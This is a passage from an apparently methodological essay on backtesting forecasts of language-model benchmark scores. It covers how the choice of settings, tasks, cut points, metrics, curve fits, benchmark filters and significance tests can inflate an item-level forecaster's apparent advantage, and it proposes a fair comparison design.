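Suppose that item-level and aggregate forecasts are equally accurate, and that one backtest measures the difference between them with a standard error of 0.44 points. That was the standard error when clustering and an exponential curve forecast eight benchmarks without an anchor. If a researcher tries K settings and reports the one most favourable to item-level forecasts, the expected apparent gain is

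0.44 × m_K × √(1 − ρ)

Here m_K is the expected value of the largest of K independent standard normal numbers, and ρ is the correlation between the results of any two settings. m_K is 1.54 for ten settings, so the best of ten independent settings will appear to gain about 0.7 points on average even if the true gain is zero.

| Settings tried | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
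| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

Results from real settings are usually correlated, because the settings share the same models and most of the same items. But there are also many settings, since eight choices with two options each give 256 combinations.

The measured gain from clustering without an anchor was 0.45 points. If the methods were equally good, the best of ten independent settings would show a gain at least that large about 80% of the time, and at least one of the ten would pass a one-sided significance test at the 5% level 40% of the time. Selection could therefore easily produce a gain of this size, though this doesn't suggest that anyone selected the result.

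*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) shows the same effect with simulated trading strategies that have no predictive power. The best in-sample result grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of strategies tried, and that strategy's advantage disappeared on separate data. Because this growth is slow, most of the inflation comes from the first few attempts.

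### Which tasks to include

A backtest favours the aggregate fit if its benchmarks scale smoothly, since one curve already describes them well. If the benchmarks were chosen with a known jump, it favours any method that tends to predict jumps.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and compared performance with validation loss, the model's error on text set aside for testing. On 18 tasks, or 39%, performance followed nearly a straight line after they transformed the loss. On the other 28, it fell with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. An aggregate sigmoid could describe some of the jumps, so 39% is not the share of tasks that a single curve can forecast. Still, a researcher could choose ten well-behaved tasks or ten irregular ones from this list, and either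 set would consist of established benchmarks.

They also found that small changes in setting could alter or reverse a trend. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when their scores were plotted against loss on C4. When the same scores were plotted against loss on a collection of computer code, the order reversed. Any forecast that predicts scores from loss therefore depends on which text is used to measure it.

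Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed a different trend there. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in the first study, which offered fewer answer choices, but followed a clean trend in the second. BoolQ showed a trend in the first study but none in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss. Performance on MMLU improved in both studies, but the shape of the trend and the noise were very different.

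The evidence comes from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement may remove some of the irregularity. They also don't compare item-level forecasts with aggregate ones. But their results mean that whether a benchmark is labeled "predictable" or "emergent" can depend on evaluation details that few readers would check.

Wu and Lo looked at three tasks without a jump: ARC, HellaSwag and a BIG-Bench task on understanding stories. Most difficulty groups in these tasks improved steadily and some stayed flat, but none showed the U-shape or its inverse. The forecasting tests of Slice-and-Sandwich cover only tasks with a jump, so they don't measure how well it forecasts tasks like these.

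### Cut points and models

A late cut point helps an aggregate sigmoid, because the fitted scores have begun to bend and the midpoint is easier to estimate. A cut point just below the rise, like the one Wu and Lo set by eye, helps a method whose curve turns upward soon after the last fitted model. An early cut point helps the no-change baseline if many of the held-out models are still on the flat part of the curve.

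The choice of cut point can greatly change the predicted timing. If a researcher lowers the cut point by a factor of ten, a rule that always predicts an imminent rise will predict that rise at a tenth of the compute.

The choice of held-out models matters too. A set that lies mostly past the rise favours any forecast with the right ceiling. The winner also changed with the choice of runs in *Skaling* (2026), which forecasts loss. Its own formula had the lowest error across 112 held-out training runs, at 0.60%. But on the runs with a near-optimal ratio of training text to parameters, a simple power law fitted separately to each ratio did better, with an error of 0.77% against 0.88%. The standard Chinchilla formula was weakest on those runs, with an error of about 3.5%, compared with 2.3% overall.

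The mix of language models used for fitting can also favour one method. Item response models need answers from many language models to estimate how difficult each item is. A large pool from different families therefore helps them, but it adds scatter to a curve fitted against compute.

### Metrics and curve families

The U-shaped pattern that Slice-and-Sandwich relies on is sensitive to the metric. The method's score uses a conditional probability, the probability of the right option divided by the total probability of all the listed options. Suppose a model gives each of four options 1% and spreads the other 96% over text that isn't an option. The right option then has a conditional probability of 25%, for a penalty of 0.56, but a raw probability of 1%, for a penalty of 0.98.

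When Wu and Lo used raw probabilities, the sharp rise disappeared on arithmetic and Persian-QA, and so did every stretch where performance got worse with scale. This would have made the results easier to forecast with a single curve. When they used accuracy, performance on the hard groups fell and then mostly stayed near zero, with no clear U-shape. They had a good reason to prefer the conditional score, since it tracks accuracy more closely than the raw one, but the patterns their method relies on are also clearest in that score.

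Changing the metric can make a forecast look more accurate without making it more informative. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary scores such as accuracy with bits per byte, which is the model's loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length. The relative forecast error was lower in bits per byte on 73% of its benchmarks. But relative errors in the two units aren't directly comparable. If bits per byte falls from 0.70 to 0.60 while accuracy rises from 20% to 40%, a forecast of no change misses the whole improvement in either unit, yet its relative error is 17% in bits per byte and 50% in accuracy. A fair test would convert both forecasts to accuracy before scoring them.

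The choice of curve leaves at least as much freedom. Wu and Lo tried polynomials of degree 3, 5 and 7 for the easy group and 2, 4 and 6 for the hard group, which makes nine combinations. By their description of the fits, only the published pair, degree 5 for the easy group and 2 for the hard group, forecast both groups well on all three datasets. They attribute the choice to a prior belief about which shapes polynomials can follow. Their paper also reports the combinations that failed, which allows readers to count them.

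The fitting software can change the forecast even when the formula stays the same. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took a standard five-parameter law for loss and four published series of small models, and searched for other parameter values that fitted each series at least as well as the usual procedure's answer. At 300 times the largest training compute, the extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the usual procedure's fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

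These results come from forecasts of loss that extrapolate further than most backtests of accuracy do. But they mean that a choice as minor as the optimiser's starting values can change a long-range forecast, which favours whichever method its inventors tuned more carefully.

### Item filters, baselines and error measures

Filtering items favours item-level methods when the filter also decides which items are scored. The predictable subset of BIG-Bench Hard contained 53% of the benchmark's items. A forecast that is exact on that subset and 10 points off on the rest has an error of 4.7 points on the full benchmark, which scoring only the subset would leave out. Even if the final score covers every item, the filter is an extra setting to adjust that an aggregate fit doesn't have.

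A weak baseline makes any new method look better. In the 70-billion-parameter test, clustering without the anchor beats the best of the four aggregate baselines by 0.45 points and the worst by 2.64. Xu and colleagues report all four, so readers can compare clustering with the best one. If they had reported only the loss-based baseline, clustering would have appeared to halve the error.

The choice of error measure can change the size of a method's advantage and sometimes which method wins. On the same eight pairs of forecasts, clustering beats the exponential curve by 0.45 points in mean error, 0.62 in root mean square error, 1.02 in largest error and 1.17 in median error. In the mixture-of-experts test, the winner depends on whether errors are averaged or wins are counted. Xu's group write that they want to optimise the worst case, but their formal objective is the average error. Both aims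 are reasonable, but a study should choose one before seeing the results.

### When is it sound to drop unreliable benchmarks?

Heineman and colleagues propose choosing benchmarks by a signal-to-noise ratio. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few training checkpoints, divided by the mean score. The signal is the largest difference in score between any two models trained with similar compute, also divided by the mean. A high ratio means that scores differ more between models than between the late checkpoints of a single model.

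The signal-to-noise ratio does predict how often small models rank pairs of training datasets in the same order as large ones, with a correlation of 0.79. Noise alone had a correlation of 0.65 with the error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's scores, and so accounted for about 43% of the variation in error between benchmarks. The group chose its measure of signal after seeing the results, keeping the one of more than 20 that best predicted correct rankings. This probably matters little here, because the next two measures did almost as well.

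They also applied the idea within benchmarks. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios improved the ranking of training datasets by 2.6 percentage points. They suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of bad questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since with 57 subjects, chance alone would put about seven there, and would put ten or more there about 8% of the time.

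Dropping noisy subjects makes sense for a developer choosing between training datasets, because the comparison needs to be reliable but doesn't need to represent all of MMLU. Dropping items with wrong answer keys is also sound, provided that someone checks the keys without looking at how models scale on those items.

The same filter is a poor idea in a test of forecasting emergence. Both parts of the ratio are divided by the mean score, so the noise becomes very large when scores are near zero. Of the individual benchmarks that Heineman's group measured at 1.5 billion parameters, only two versions of the programming test MBPP and a 500-problem subset of MATH had ratios below 2, all of them about 0.9. At 7 billion parameters and eight times the compute, their ratios were between 3.6 and 5.1. OpenBookQA and BoolQ, which would have passed a cutoff of 2 at the smaller size, were less reliable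 than any of the three at the larger size. A filter based on small models would therefore have removed the benchmarks on which larger models became distinguishable, which are the ones a forecaster of emergence most needs to test.

Researchers can reduce noise without dropping anything. Heineman's group averaged the scores of several late checkpoints of each small model, which lowered the forecast error on 20 of 30 benchmarks. Researchers can also compare the difference between two forecasts' errors with the target model's own noise. If the model's score on a benchmark moves by 2 points between checkpoints, a half-point difference between the errors there means very little.

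### Smooth metrics found afterwards

Critics of smooth metrics object that hindsight can make any rise look predictable. If four models, each with ten times the compute of the last, score 1%, 2%, 40% and 90%, relabelling those scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 turns the curve into a straight line. Extending the line gives the next model a 5, but nobody knows what accuracy a 5 stands for, because the relabelling came from the four known scores. Accuracy was the usual metric before anyone studied emergence, so nobody picked it to produce a jump.

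The objection doesn't apply to a transformation fixed in advance. If someone had chosen log-odds before testing the larger models, fitted a line to the small models' results and correctly predicted the next accuracy, the success would count in full. It would also count if a metric chosen on one set of benchmarks kept rising smoothly on new ones. A researcher could easily have thought of giving partial credit for nearly correct answers without knowing about emergence, so a smooth metric is suspect only if its choice depended on the scores it was meant to predict, not merely because it came second.

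### A fair comparison

The design has four forecasts for each target. Two use accuracy and two use a continuous metric, and within each pair one fits the whole benchmark and the other fits groups. All four are converted to accuracy before they are scored. The errors in this table are invented to show how to read the design.

| | Accuracy | Continuous metric |
|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 10 points | 7 points |
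| Difficulty groups | 9 points | 5 points |

A paper that compared only the top left with the bottom right would report a gain of 5 points for its item-level method. Grouping accounts for 1 of those points if measured with accuracy and 2 if measured with the continuous metric, and most of the rest comes from the change of metric.

A backtest can then include a placebo that assigns items at random to groups of the same sizes and runs the same procedure. If every group gets a polynomial of the same degree, random groups reproduce the whole-benchmark forecast exactly, by the least-squares identity. In a method like Slice-and-Sandwich, random groups keep the mixture of polynomial degrees and the omitted middle group but remove the information about difficulty. If they forecast as well as the real groups, difficulty wasn't the source of the gain. Repeating the random assignment 99 times gives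 a simple test, because if difficulty made no difference, the real grouping would beat all 99 random ones only once in 100 trials. The models used to sort items by difficulty should still be different from those used to fit the polynomials.

The item-level forecast and the single curve should have the same flexibility and the same outside data. If the curves for groups of items get adjustable floors and ceilings, so should the single curve. If one method uses 100 answers per item, an anchor model or item difficulties calibrated on models of the target size, the other should get the same information in a form it can use. It is better to set the complexity of both methods by the same rule than to require equal numbers of parameters, because five group curves will always have more parameters than one curve.

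That rule should work on an earlier cut point. With the eight small models from the 70-billion-parameter test, for example, a researcher could fit on the five smallest, tune every setting on the next three, freeze the settings, refit on all eight and forecast the target once. Lourie and colleagues used a similar split to predict loss in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitting on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, validating on 67 to 134 million and testing on 268 million. Forcing two exponents in their formula to be equal slightly improved the test result but made the validation result worse, so a researcher would have adopted that change only by tuning on the test model.

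A method can still win by luck at a single final cut point, so the comparison should cover several and report the error at each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a scaling law by its predictions for held-out runs "at the scale where decisions will actually be made". For emergence, that means including cut points well below the rise. To make it possible to count false alarms, the benchmarks should also include some that improve steadily and some that stay flat over the whole range, chosen by a rule that doesn't use the held-out scores.

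The uncertainty has to reflect the number of model families as well as the number of tasks. Suppose the true advantage of one method varies between families with standard deviation f, between tasks with standard deviation t, and from one family-task pair to another with standard deviation e. With F families and T tasks, the variance of the average advantage is

f²/F + t²/T + e²/(FT)

If all three standard deviations are 1 point, one family and eight tasks give a standard error of 1.12 points. Using 80 tasks reduces it only to 1.01 points, because there is still one family. Using five families with the original eight tasks reduces it to 0.59 points.

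The last step is to register the forecasts before the target models exist. The registration should include the code, the settings, the list of benchmarks, the error measure and a plan for what to do if a developer changes the test format. It should also include forecasts that scores will not rise, since a group that publishes only its predicted jumps has selected its cases in advance.

### Testing the difference between two forecasters

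Economists usually compare two forecasters with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each target i, take the absolute or squared errors of both forecasts and subtract one from the other to get d_i. The test asks whether the average difference d̄ is further from zero than chance would explain. Its statistic for n targets is

DM = d̄ / √( (γ₀ + 2Σγ_k) / n )

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γ_k is the covariance between differences k periods apart. For forecasts made h periods ahead, the sum runs from k = 1 to h − 1, because such forecasts overlap and tend to go wrong together. In a large sample, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution if the methods are equally accurate, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The forecast errors themselves needn't be normal, and the two methods' errors may be correlated with each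 other, as they usually are when both use the same data.

With few targets, the test's variance estimate is unreliable and the normal threshold is too lenient. A common remedy is to apply a correction and use Student's t distribution, which raises the threshold to 2.36 for eight targets and 4.30 for three. The backtest by Pimpale's group, for example, has only three forecast periods.

Clustering's average gain over the exponential curve without an anchor, d̄, is 0.45 points, with a standard error of 0.44. The test statistic is about 1.0, and a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about a third of the time. To be significant, the average gain would have to exceed 1 point, which is a third of the exponential curve's error. The covariance terms can't correct for the eight benchmarks sharing a target model, because they apply only to targets ordered in time.

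If the true gain were 0.45 points and the differences kept their observed standard deviation of 1.23, a researcher would need about 60 independent targets for an 80% chance of detecting it. No developer trains 60 independent frontier models, but series of small models could supply that many at a tolerable cost. The test also assumes that the two forecasters were fixed in advance. If the researcher first picked the best of ten settings, the threshold no longer gives the stated false-positive rate, and the selected settings need to be tested on new targets.
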